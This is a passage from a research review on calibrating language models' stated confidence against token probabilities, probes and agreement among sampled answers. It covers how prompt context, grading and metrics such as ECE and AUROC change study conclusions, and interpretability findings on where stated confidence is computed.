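| StrategyQA (yes/no) | 0.15 → 0.14 | 0.22 → 0.18 | 0.28 → 0.18 |

The gain was usually smaller on maths and yes/no questions than on trivia, perhaps partly because there was less to correct, since a guess on a yes/no question is right half the time. Li and colleagues report that the trained models had a slightly lower AUROC when they had to write "high", "medium" or "low" than when they gave numbers, but still a higher one than other trained models using the same words.

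Cacioli tested whether confidence training on free-form questions carries over to questions with lettered options. He trained Gemma 3 4B on 2,000 TriviaQA questions, with confidence labels from 5% to 95% based on how many of ten sampled answers were right. His first version left out questions whose most common sampled answer was wrong, so nearly every label was high, and the AUROC fell to 0.51. With all the questions included, the AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.77 on new trivia questions, but only from 0.54 to 0.62 on MMLU, which uses lettered options.

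The trained model almost always stated a confidence of either 5% or 95% on the trivia questions. Answers given 95% confidence were right 77% of the time and answers given 5% were right 22% of the time, for an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.18. Its trivia accuracy also fell from 57% to 50%.

The MMLU result is harder to trust, because accuracy there rose from 54% to 77%, an implausible gain from training on trivia. The training had changed the layout of the model's replies, and Cacioli used a different program to read them, so the two AUROC values come from different sets of answers. He calls the result exploratory and says it needs replication.

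## Why do studies disagree on whether stated confidence or token probability is better?

Researchers comparing a model's stated confidence with probabilities taken from the model itself have reached different conclusions. Tian and colleagues found stated confidence better calibrated. A 2024 study by Ni and colleagues found token probabilities better on less common questions, and Xiong and colleagues found agreement among sampled answers better than stated confidence. Kim and Kang, who summarize these results, show that the text placed before an answer can change which method does better, even when the answer stays the same.

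The three earlier studies also compared stated confidence with different measures. Tian and colleagues didn't have token probabilities, so they estimated an answer's probability from ten samples. Ni and colleagues used token probabilities, but under a prompt that also asked the model to mark its answer as certain or uncertain. Xiong and colleagues counted how many sampled answers agreed. Tian's and Xiong's measures are similar, yet stated confidence did better in one study and worse in the other. The studies also used different models, questions and prompts, so we can't tell from the published results what caused the disagreement.

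Kim and Kang reviewed 12 such studies, which used 15 methods of measuring the probability. The studies specified the prompt for 11 of these methods, and six of those prompts didn't ask for confidence. The review shows that conventions differ, but not how common each one is, because Kim and Kang picked the studies through a targeted search.

### The same answer in three contexts

To test how much the prompt matters, Kim and Kang gave five open instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters questions from TriviaQA, SciQ, TruthfulQA and four MMLU subjects, without any answer options. This made 20 combinations of model and dataset, with 734 to 1,155 questions each. They used Tian and colleagues' request for a best guess and its probability. The answer, the stated confidence and the grade then stayed fixed, while the researchers calculated the answer-string probability (the geometric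 mean over the answer's tokens) in three contexts:

- **Bare question:** the user's message contains the question and "Answer:", and the answer begins the assistant's message.
- **Moved label:** the user's message contains only the question, and "Answer:" begins the assistant's message.
- **Original prompt:** the user's message asks for a guess and its probability, and "Guess:" begins the assistant's message. The model wrote the answer in this context.

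The table gives averages over the 20 combinations.

| Score | Average score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.81 to 0.91 | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Answer-string probability, bare question | 0.149 | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Answer-string probability, moved label | 0.185 | 0.297 | 0.549 |
| Answer-string probability, original prompt | 0.732 | 0.308 | 0.757 |

The range for stated confidence runs from its average for wrong answers to its average for right ones.

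With the bare question, stated confidence and token probability differed in ECE by 0.304 on average, regardless of which was better. Switching to the original prompt changed this gap by 0.287. For AUROC, the gap was 0.145 and changed by 0.189. Under each metric, the better method changed in 8 of the 20 combinations, counting only cases where the 95% intervals ruled out a tie in both contexts.

Larger models behaved the same way. For Qwen2.5 models with 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters, the gap changed by 0.34 to 0.36 in ECE and 0.27 to 0.30 in AUROC. It changed about half as much in the base versions of the five main models (0.14 in both metrics), although many of the base versions' replies were unusable.

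### Why ECE and AUROC give different verdicts

Using the original prompt instead of the bare question raised the average AUROC of the answer-string probability from 0.568 to 0.757, but its average ECE was 0.31 with both. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, which the original prompt improved in all 20 combinations. ECE compares the level of the scores with accuracy. The original prompt lowered ECE in some combinations and raised it in others, so the average hardly changed.

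Whether the bare question or the original prompt gives the lower ECE depends on how hard the questions are. The average probability was below accuracy in 18 combinations with the bare question and above accuracy in all 20 with the original prompt. ECE is at least as large as the distance between average confidence and accuracy. If a model is right 70% of the time, the bare question's average score of 0.149 gives an ECE of at least 0.55, and the original prompt's average of 0.732 gives at least 0.03. If the model is right 30% of the time, the minimums are 0.15 and 0.43. They are equal at an accuracy of 44%, halfway between the two average scores.

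Kim and Kang found a boundary close to this. The original prompt gave the lower ECE in 8 of the 10 combinations with accuracy above 50%, and in none with accuracy below 50%. The boundary would shift away from 50% for models whose average probabilities were higher or lower.

Stated confidence averaged between 0.81 and 0.91, so the halfway point between it and the bare-question probability is also near 50%. Under ECE, stated confidence should therefore tend to score better on easy questions and the bare-question probability on hard ones, even if neither separates right answers from wrong ones. Two studies could reach opposite conclusions just because one used easier questions.

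The grading rule can have the same effect because it changes accuracy. Requiring an exact match lowered average accuracy by ten points on the datasets other than TruthfulQA. With the bare question, accuracy moved closer to the token probability and further from stated confidence, so the ECE gap moved by 0.181 in favour of the token probability. With the original prompt, both scores were too high, so both ECEs rose by about the same amount and the gap moved by only 0.005.

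### Which part of the prompt matters

The original prompt differs from the bare question in several ways, so Kim and Kang added its parts one at a time. The table shows the AUROC and the average answer-string probability for the same answers, with either "Answer:" or "Guess:" at the start of the assistant's message. The AUROC of stated confidence is 0.70 throughout.

| User's message | AUROC, "Answer:" | AUROC, "Guess:" | Average, "Answer:" | Average, "Guess:" |
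|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Question with an instruction to give only a short guess | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Original prompt without the request for a probability | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Full original prompt | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.73 |

Most of the improvement came from telling the model to give only a short guess. Asking for a probability hardly changed the AUROC after "Guess:", although it raised the average score.

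A likely reason is that a chat model normally answers a bare question with a sentence. A short answer then starts with an improbable token, which lowers its score even if the model is sure of the fact. Suppose the first token has a probability of 0.01 and each later token has 0.95. A one-token answer then scores 0.01, while a four-token answer scores 0.30, because the score is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. The score would rank these answers by length. This explanation is an inference, but it fits the very low average for the bare question.

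A prompt that doesn't ask for confidence is not necessarily a neutral baseline. The moved-label prompt and the short-guess prompt both leave out the request for confidence, yet the better method differed between them in four combinations under ECE and three under AUROC. With the short-guess prompt as the baseline, switching to the original prompt moved the gap by only 0.113 in ECE and 0.050 in AUROC, and none of the reversals was statistically clear.

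Kim and Kang also had the models answer under the short-guess instruction and scored those answers by token probability in several contexts. Token probability ranked the answers best in the prompt that had produced them, with an AUROC of 0.775, compared with 0.730 in the original prompt and 0.573 with the bare question. Kim and Kang recommend that when a model scores its own answer to decide whether to give it, the scoring should use the prompt that generated the answer.

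A recalibration fitted to scores from one prompt also doesn't transfer to scores from another. Applying a recalibration fitted in one context to scores from the other made the Brier score 0.05 to 0.15 worse than using one fitted in the same context as the scores. A cut-off chosen under a test prompt may therefore fail in a product that uses a different prompt.

### Lettered options

Kim and Kang repeated the test on SciQ and MMLU with four lettered options. Changing the prompt moved the ECE gap between the two methods by 0.057 or less for four of the five models, but for Qwen3.5-9B it moved the gap by 0.343 on SciQ and 0.148 on MMLU. The AUROC gap moved by 0.043 on average, and the prompt never changed which method was better by that measure.

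Using lettered answers may only partly explain this stability. The baseline prompt in this test already included an instruction to give one letter and no explanation, so it resembled the short-guess instruction. In the free-form test, replacing the short-guess instruction with the original prompt changed the AUROC gap by 0.050, about the same as with letters. A lettered test with a bare question as its baseline would show how much the letters contribute.

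### What stated confidence responds to

The stated number stayed fixed in these experiments, but it can depend on details of the answer being judged. Kim and Kang placed an answer of their choice after "Guess:" and had the model write only the probability. The model gave the right answer just 0.056 more confidence than a plausible wrong answer from another model. It rated the right answer higher in 32% of the pairs, the same in 46% and lower in 22%.

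The wording of a right answer had a larger effect. TriviaQA lists several accepted forms of each answer, and the models gave the main form 0.114 more confidence than the first alternative. The models also tend to use the main form themselves, and it matched their own right answers 77% of the time, compared with 18% for the alternative. When the right answer appeared in the alternative form, the models gave it slightly less confidence than the plausible wrong answer.

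The small difference of 0.056 probably understates what the models can do on ordinary questions. The plausible wrong answers came from another model's mistakes, so the questions that had one were hard. The tested models answered 24% of them correctly, compared with 77% of the rest. A model that doesn't know the answer has little basis for preferring the right one. The models gave much lower confidence, 0.18 on average, to answers that belonged to a different question.

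Models also gave their own wrong answers about as much confidence as the right answers, and 0.044 more than another model's wrong answers. Nothing in the prompt identified who wrote an answer, unlike in the experiment that put answers in the user's or the assistant's message, so the models may find their own wrong answers more plausible.

### Small models on harder and easier questions

*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) tested 15 open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using five prompt wordings and 500 questions from each of five benchmarks. It compared stated confidence with letter probability for five of the instruction-tuned models. The table shows the results on MMLU-Pro.

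| Model | Accuracy | ECE, letter probability | ECE, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 16% | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26% | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Phi-4-mini | 29% | 0.19 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 23% | 0.09 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B | 28% | 0.13 | 0.71 |

Letter probability was better calibrated for every model. On average, stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy. On the four easier benchmarks, however, neither method was consistently better. The difference in ECE ranged from about 0.32 in favour of stated confidence to 0.30 in favour of letter probability. We would expect this pattern if the models state high confidence regardless of difficulty.

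How the letter probability is calculated can change the result just as much. Rescaling the raw letter probabilities changed the expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.149 on average. With one prompt, rescaling lowered Mistral 7B's ECE on film reviews from 0.891 to 0.066.

### GPT-4o mini on two kinds of question

In *I-CALM*, Zong and colleagues found the two signals much closer together. GPT-4o mini answered 14,267 free-form questions from PopQA and stated its confidence in the same reply, and the researchers took the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. The ECE was 0.38 to 0.39 for stated confidence and about 0.41 for token probability, and both had Brier scores of about 0.35. The model was right 38% of the time, and both signals were far too high. Both were also above accuracy with Kim and Kang's original prompt.

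The same model then answered 7,870 MMLU-Pro questions with lettered options, reasoning step by step before each answer. The researchers asked each question ten times and took the median of each score. The table shows results for four of the nine subjects and one of the five prompt wordings.

| Subject | Accuracy | ECE, stated | ECE, letter | Brier, stated | Brier, letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
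| Biology | 81% | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Economics | 75% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| History | 59% | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Law | 39% | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.55 |

Zong and colleagues call stated confidence and letter probability comparable, which is fair for most subjects. Their Law results can't show which is better, because the ECE and Brier score published for letter probability can't both describe the same scores. The ECE strongly favours letter probability, while the Brier score favours stated confidence. A group of answers with confidence *c* and accuracy *a* has a Brier score of (*c* − *a*)² + *a*(1 − *a*), which is never more than 0.25 + 0.75|*c* − *a*|. An ECE of 0.26 therefore limits the Brier score to about 0.44, or 0.49 after allowing for different confidences within the ten groups. The published value is 0.55, and four of the five prompt wordings have the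 same problem.

On the same benchmark, the probability of the answer letter was clearly better than stated confidence for the small models, but the two nearly tied for GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini was much more accurate, so high stated confidence was less of an overestimate. It also reasoned before giving its letter, and a letter that follows a written conclusion usually has a high probability, even when the conclusion is wrong.

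In one comparison on Llama 3 8B, the better method depended on the metric. Token probability had the lower ECE on PopQA (0.44 against 0.53). Stated confidence was slightly better for choosing which answers to give. Of the 45% of answers each method ranked highest, 57% were wrong with stated confidence and 61% with token probability. The answers came from two different prompts, so the comparison didn't hold the answers fixed.

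### Long answers and agreement among samples

Müller and colleagues scored the same stored replies from instruction-tuned and reasoning models with four methods: stated confidence, P(True), agreement among ten samples, and claim-conditioned probability. Claim-conditioned probability adjusts each token's probability for alternatives with the same meaning, then multiplies the adjusted values across the whole reply. The questions, mostly in science, came from four multiple-choice and three arithmetic datasets. They presented each multiple-choice option separately and had the model reason about whether it was right.

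Only agreement was well calibrated. Stated confidence clustered at a few high values, with some improvement in OpenAI's gpt-oss models, and P(True) was often close to 1. Claim-conditioned probability was too low because it multiplies probabilities across tokens and the replies were long, averaging 286 tokens on the simplest arithmetic set and 2,403 on GPQA. Even if every token had a probability of 0.99, the product would be 0.06 for 286 tokens and about 3 in 100 billion for 2,403. Token probability therefore performed poorly in a form that few would choose for a short answer.

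Müller and colleagues summarize calibration partly by the correlation between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers. This correlation doesn't measure whether confidence matches accuracy, so confidence that is always half the accuracy would get a perfect score. It also weights all groups equally, however few answers they contain. The multiple-choice and arithmetic sets contain different questions, so the study can't isolate the effect of format, although agreement did best on both.

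### Confidence in an answer or uncertainty about a question

Results can also conflict when both measures are stated numbers. *CritiCal*, by Zong and colleagues, compared stated confidence in the answer with stated uncertainty about the question. On average, confidence had the lower ECE on multiple-choice questions, and uncertainty had the lower ECE on open-ended ones. But GPT-4o was an exception on StrategyQA's yes/no questions, where uncertainty had an ECE of 0.079 and confidence 0.103.

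Which request did better also depended on the metric. For Qwen2.5 7B on the maths problems in MATH-Perturb, asking for uncertainty gave the lower ECE (0.587 against 0.609), but asking for confidence gave the higher AUROC (0.571 against 0.525). The two requests used separate prompts, which changed the answers. GPT-4o's accuracy on MATH-Perturb was 42.4% with one and 44.5% with the other, so a half-point difference in ECE doesn't show which request is better.

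### What a comparison has to state

Kim and Kang propose a list of details that researchers should report, and Karmakar and Chatterjee propose another. The table combines the items that are relevant to comparing methods and gives evidence for each. A "gap" is the difference between stated confidence and token probability.

| What to report | Evidence that it matters | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt and settings that produced the answer | In the original prompt, an answer written there scored 0.187 higher than one written under another prompt | Kim and Kang |
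| The full text before the answer when measuring its probability, including the chat template | Changing it moved the gap by 0.287 in ECE and 0.189 in AUROC | Kim and Kang |
| Whether the scored answer is the model's own | Scoring the reference answer instead moved the ECE gap by up to 0.224 | Kim and Kang |
| How the token probabilities are combined | Using only the first token moved the ECE gap by 0.05 to 0.06 | Kim and Kang |
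| Whether letter probabilities are rescaled | Rescaling changed the ECE by 0.149 | Karmakar and Chatterjee |
| The rules for extracting and grading answers | Reading only the first character of step-by-step replies cut accuracy on ARC-Challenge from 80% to 14% | Karmakar and Chatterjee |
| A ranking measure such as AUROC beside ECE | AUROC rose by 0.189 while the average ECE stayed the same | Kim and Kang |
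| How the ECE is calculated | Other estimators moved the gap by 0.027 or less | Kim and Kang |
| Intervals for the gap | Only 8 of 13 apparent reversals under AUROC were statistically clear | Kim and Kang |
| The share of replies with a usable number | With one prompt wording, it was below 5% for Mistral 7B on three of five datasets | Karmakar and Chatterjee |
| The source and exact wording of any supplied answer | Another accepted wording changed stated confidence by 0.114 | Kim and Kang |

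The ARC-Challenge result shows why researchers should also keep the full replies. The models had usually reached the right letter, but their replies began with words such as "Let" or "First". When Karmakar and Chatterjee searched the same replies for the final answer, they recovered 94% of the lost accuracy. A grading error like this would distort every confidence measure, because they all depend on the same grades.

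They also recommend asking for stated confidence in at least two ways. When they asked for a percentage instead of a decimal, stated confidence on MMLU-Pro was still above both accuracy and letter probability for all five models, but its value changed, by less than 0.10 for four of them.

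## Do the different methods read the same internal signal?

If changing the prompt can reverse which method looks better, the methods may not be measuring the same thing. A model may compute a single estimate of whether its answer is right, and letter probability, answer-string probability, P(True) and stated confidence may all be noisy readings of it. Alternatively, these may be separate behaviours that correlate because they all tend to be higher on easy questions.

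### What each explanation predicts

Suppose two methods give scores *x* and *y*, and both read one estimate *s* with independent noise. Then

$$\text{corr}(x, y) = \text{corr}(x, s) \cdot \text{corr}(y, s).$$

Two methods that each correlate at 0.8 with the same internal estimate should correlate at 0.64 with each other. A new question format could add noise to one method's readings or shift their scale, but the methods should still rank answers in roughly the same order. Anything that changes the estimate itself should change all the readings.

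If the methods are separate behaviours, a new format can change one score without changing the others. The correlation between methods should also be weaker across different answers to the same question, because the question's difficulty is constant.

Some behavioural results fit better with the methods measuring separate behaviours than with a shared signal. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues moved an answer from the user's message to the assistant's, P(True), the stated percentage and the verbal scale all rose in each of the six models. In rank correlations calculated from their table, the rise in P(True) was unrelated to the rise in the percentage (−0.09) or the verbal scale (0.03), but the rises in the percentage and the verbal scale were correlated (0.66). Six models are too few for a firm conclusion, and each method has its own scale, so a shared estimate could still lie behind all three.

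### Looking inside a model

Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers for every token the model processes. This list is the model's internal state at that point, and researchers study these states with probes and interventions.

A probe is a simple formula, usually a weighted sum of the numbers in the state, that a researcher fits to predict something such as whether the answer is right. If the probe succeeds on new questions, the state contains that information, but the model may not use it. The researcher fits the probe on labelled answers, so some of its good calibration comes from those labels.

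In an intervention, researchers change the model's internal state and see whether its output changes. This can show that the state affects the output, but not what the state represents. A change that makes a model write "95" instead of "60" may have altered its estimate of how likely it is to be right, or only its tendency to write high numbers.

### Where stated confidence comes from

A model could work out its stated confidence either when the prompt asks for it or earlier. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, tested this mainly on Gemma 3 27B with TriviaQA questions. The prompt contained, in order, the question, the model's earlier answer and a request to choose a confidence phrase. A model processes text from left to right, so its state at the line break after the answer can't contain information about the request that follows.

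The researchers changed the state at that line break in several ways:

- Adding a direction that separates high-confidence from low-confidence cases raised the stated confidence, and subtracting it lowered the stated confidence.
- Scrambling the answer made confidence collapse to the lowest level, and restoring only the original state at the line break partly recovered it.
- Copying the state from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one lowered the stated confidence, although the question and answer stayed the same.

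The same changes one token later had no effect. Changes at the line break mattered most around layers 21 to 26, while changes at the last token of the prompt mattered most after layer 30. This order suggests that the model stores a confidence signal just after the answer and retrieves it later to state its confidence.

To trace the signal's route to the stated number, the researchers used a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9, and blocked the model's attention to particular tokens. Blocking the last token's attention to the question and answer changed about 10% of the replies, no more than a control did. Blocking its attention to the line break changed about 21%, so the line break is one source of the stated number, but most replies stayed the same without it. In the longer prompt, blocking attention to the line break had no effect, perhaps because the signal also passed through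 the many tokens in between.

Confidence was stored at a similar position with a 0 to 100 scale, on maths and MMLU questions, and in Qwen 2.5 7B. The reasoning model Magistral Small stored confidence both there and across its written reasoning. The mechanism seems to carry over between free-form and multiple-choice questions, which supports the idea that stated confidence in different formats comes from one shared source. These results don't show that P(True) or letter probabilities come from the same source.

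### How much stated confidence shares with token probability

In the TriviaQA experiments, six measures based on the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.32. If the combined measures and stated confidence were equally noisy readings of the same estimate, each would correlate with that estimate at √0.32, or 0.57, and about two thirds of the variance in each would be noise.

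A probe on the model's internal state at the line break explained 38% of the variance in stated confidence, though the paper gives about 75% elsewhere. The model therefore systematically computes much of the variation in stated confidence that looks like noise when compared with the token probabilities.

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that stated confidence reflects a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. The evidence for "richer" is limited, because an additional component can help explain the stated number without helping to predict whether the answer is correct. Average token probability separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.75 compared with 0.71. The additional component could partly be a habit, such as giving higher numbers to certain kinds of question.

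In another test, changing the state at the colon just before the answer, which determines the answer's first token, had no effect on stated confidence. This rules out that the model simply copies its certainty about the first token. Certainty about later tokens could still matter, since the states that produce them lie within the answer, not at the colon.

### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

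Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, compared two probes in the base version of Qwen2.5 7B. One predicted the model's accuracy on a question, measured over 50 attempts, and the other predicted its stated confidence. On new questions, the probes explained up to 55% of the variance in accuracy and 85% in stated confidence.

Each probe's weights define a direction in the space of internal states. Two directions have a cosine similarity of 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The similarity between these two probes stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar report the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and conclude that the model contains the information needed for a good estimate, but its stated confidence doesn't reflect it.

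Perpendicular directions can still give correlated readings. For weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and states with covariance matrix Σ, the correlation between the two readings is

$$\frac{w_1^\top \Sigma\, w_2}{\sqrt{(w_1^\top \Sigma\, w_1)(w_2^\top \Sigma\, w_2)}}.$$

A low cosine similarity between two probes' directions is by itself weak evidence that they read separate signals. Suppose a state has only two numbers, which have equal variance and a correlation of 0.9. If one probe reads the first number and the other reads the second, their directions are perpendicular, but their readings have a correlation of 0.9.

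Their further checks give stronger evidence. They found ten directions that predict accuracy and ten that predict stated confidence. Removing the accuracy directions from the states left the confidence probe with 96% to 99% of its explained variance, and removing the confidence directions left the accuracy probe with 72% to 96%. The strongest correlation between combinations of the two sets was 0.40, and in most layers it was between 0.23 and 0.36, so the two signals are weakly related.

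However, their confidence prompt told the model not to solve the problem, but to estimate how likely it was to solve it correctly. This estimate is closer to Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK) than to confidence in a particular answer, so the result may not apply to a model that rates an answer it has already given.

Miao and Ungar then compared this prompt with a joint prompt that asked for both a confidence and a solution. This time they measured each direction as the difference between the average states of high and low cases. The similarity between the accuracy and confidence directions reached +0.26 with the confidence prompt and −0.63 with the joint prompt, at different layers. They attribute the reversal to reasoning interfering with confidence, but the joint prompt asked for the confidence first, and they took the states from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning.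 The reversal is better evidence that these directions depend on the wording of the request, which makes it harder to treat either one as the model's fixed signal for confidence.

The researchers also adjusted the model's state for each question until its stated confidence matched the accuracy probe's prediction. The ECE fell from 0.15 to 0.04 for Llama, from 0.35 to 0.03 for Mistral and from 0.36 to 0.11 for Qwen. This shows that the accuracy information is available and that the stated confidence can be moved to match it. It doesn't show that the model ever uses this information to set its stated confidence without such an adjustment.

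### The components that raise confidence in wrong answers

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the components that make a model state high confidence in wrong answers. They had Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B answer factual questions and then rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 99. They replaced the model's wrong answer with the right one and kept the cases where this sharply lowered the model's preference for high numbers over low ones. They compared the two versions to trace which components had raised the confidence.

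A small group of components in the middle and late layers produced most of the preference for high numbers. Removing 3,000 of more than 500,000 connections in each model cut that preference by 74% to 79%. In both models, eight of the ten most important components were the same for PopQA's free-form questions and MMLU's multiple-choice questions. This may help explain why stated confidence changes so little with question format. But a model would probably use many of the same components to write any confidence number, even if those components received an accurate estimate from elsewhere.

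The experiment also included other replacement answers with Qwen2.5 3B. One question asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, and the model had wrongly answered "architect". The table shows the average change in the preference for high numbers.

| Replacement for the model's answer | Example | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | politician | −8.50 |
| Another wording of the right answer | political leader | −8.24 |
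| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 |
| Unrelated answer of similar length | board game | −8.68 |

Every replacement lowered confidence by about the same amount, so these components don't respond to whether the answer is right. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model is confident in what it said rather than in what is true. This fits the finding that models are more confident in answers that appear in the assistant's message. Cacioli also cites *ADVICE* (Seo, Lim and Kim, 2026), which identifies stated confidence that doesn't depend on the answer as a main cause of overconfidence.

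The conclusion covers only the selected cases. Zhao and colleagues excluded cases where putting in the right answer raised the model's confidence from the main analysis. When they traced the excluded cases separately, none of the ten most important components matched those of the first group. The same model may therefore have a different route that does respond to right answers.

Only three of the ten most important components were the same for overconfidence and for retrieving the answer. This supports the view that answering and stating confidence use separate mechanisms, at least in a model with 3 billion parameters.

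Weakening the overconfidence components improved calibration. In Llama 3.2 3B, replacing their states with averages cut the ECE on PopQA from 0.570 to 0.018 and the Brier score from 0.495 to 0.161. But a constant confidence of 20% would score about as well if 20% of the answers were right. Without an AUROC, we can't tell whether the intervention revealed a better estimate of correctness or just lowered confidence on every answer. The gains were much smaller on MMLU, where the models were already less overconfident.

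### Hidden-state probes and stated confidence

Probes often predict correctness much better than the model's stated confidence does. For Gemma 3 4B on TriviaQA, Cacioli measured an AUROC of 0.55 for stated confidence, 0.70 for the entropy of the first token's probabilities, and between 0.62 and 0.84 for probes, depending on the layer and token they read.

Xi and colleagues tested reasoning models and read the state between the written reasoning and the final answer. They fitted the probe on 10,000 TriviaQA questions and applied it unchanged to three other question sets. The table shows the results for Qwen3 14B.

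| Questions | Accuracy | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 73% | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| EntityQuestions | 27% | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Natural Questions | 44% | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| SimpleQA | 7% | 0.66 | 0.08 |

The probe also ranked answers better on EntityQuestions, with an AUROC of 0.91 against 0.81. Its ranking carried over to maths problems, but its probabilities were no longer calibrated.

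Much of the probe's advantage comes from separating questions the model can answer from those it can't. Between right and wrong answers to the same question, the probe's AUROC was only 0.65 for Qwen3 14B and 0.64 for Ministral 3 8B, no better than counting how often each answer came up. Choosing the sampled answer with the highest probe score was about as accurate as a majority vote. So the probe mostly reads an estimate of how hard the question is for the model, which is also why methods correlate under the separate-behaviours explanation.

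The comparison within questions doesn't cover errors that a model makes every time, because it requires at least one right answer among the samples. The probe can score individual wrong answers too high. Asked which UK city was first to be a European City of Culture, Qwen3 14B answered York with 85% confidence. The right answer is Glasgow, but the probe gave York 66%.

Xi and colleagues then trained models to state the probe's score, using the models' own sampled reasoning with the confidence numbers replaced by that score. On questions outside the training set, Qwen3 14B's ECE fell from 0.54 to 0.11. So a model's stated confidence can carry this signal after training, though it mostly didn't before.

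### The best case for each explanation

In the strongest version of the shared-signal explanation, every method captures part of one rich internal state, rather than reading a single estimate. Kumaran and colleagues found support for this view in the abstention experiments (a separate study from the one on the line break) by probing the model's internal state before it answered. They call the option probabilities and stated confidence "lossy readouts of a richer internal representation". Methods would then differ because of what each one leaves out and because of output habits, such as a preference for 95.

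This version is hard to refute because a rich enough internal state could produce almost any pattern of disagreement between methods. In the same experiments, option probability and stated confidence each helped predict whether a model would decline to answer, even after controlling for the other. Two noisy readings of a single estimate would also each improve the prediction, so this result fits both explanations.

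Some evidence suggests that the different methods measure separate behaviours. Researchers have found largely different internal directions for accuracy and stated confidence, and components that raise confidence whether or not the answer is correct. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that distillation, which trains one model to imitate another, changed models' internal confidence but not necessarily how decisive their wording was.

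Most of this evidence comes from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, whose stated confidence is especially uninformative. Larger models may connect the signals better. Xia and colleagues found that larger models gave more consistent confidence across differently worded requests, but a model that always gives high numbers would also be consistent.
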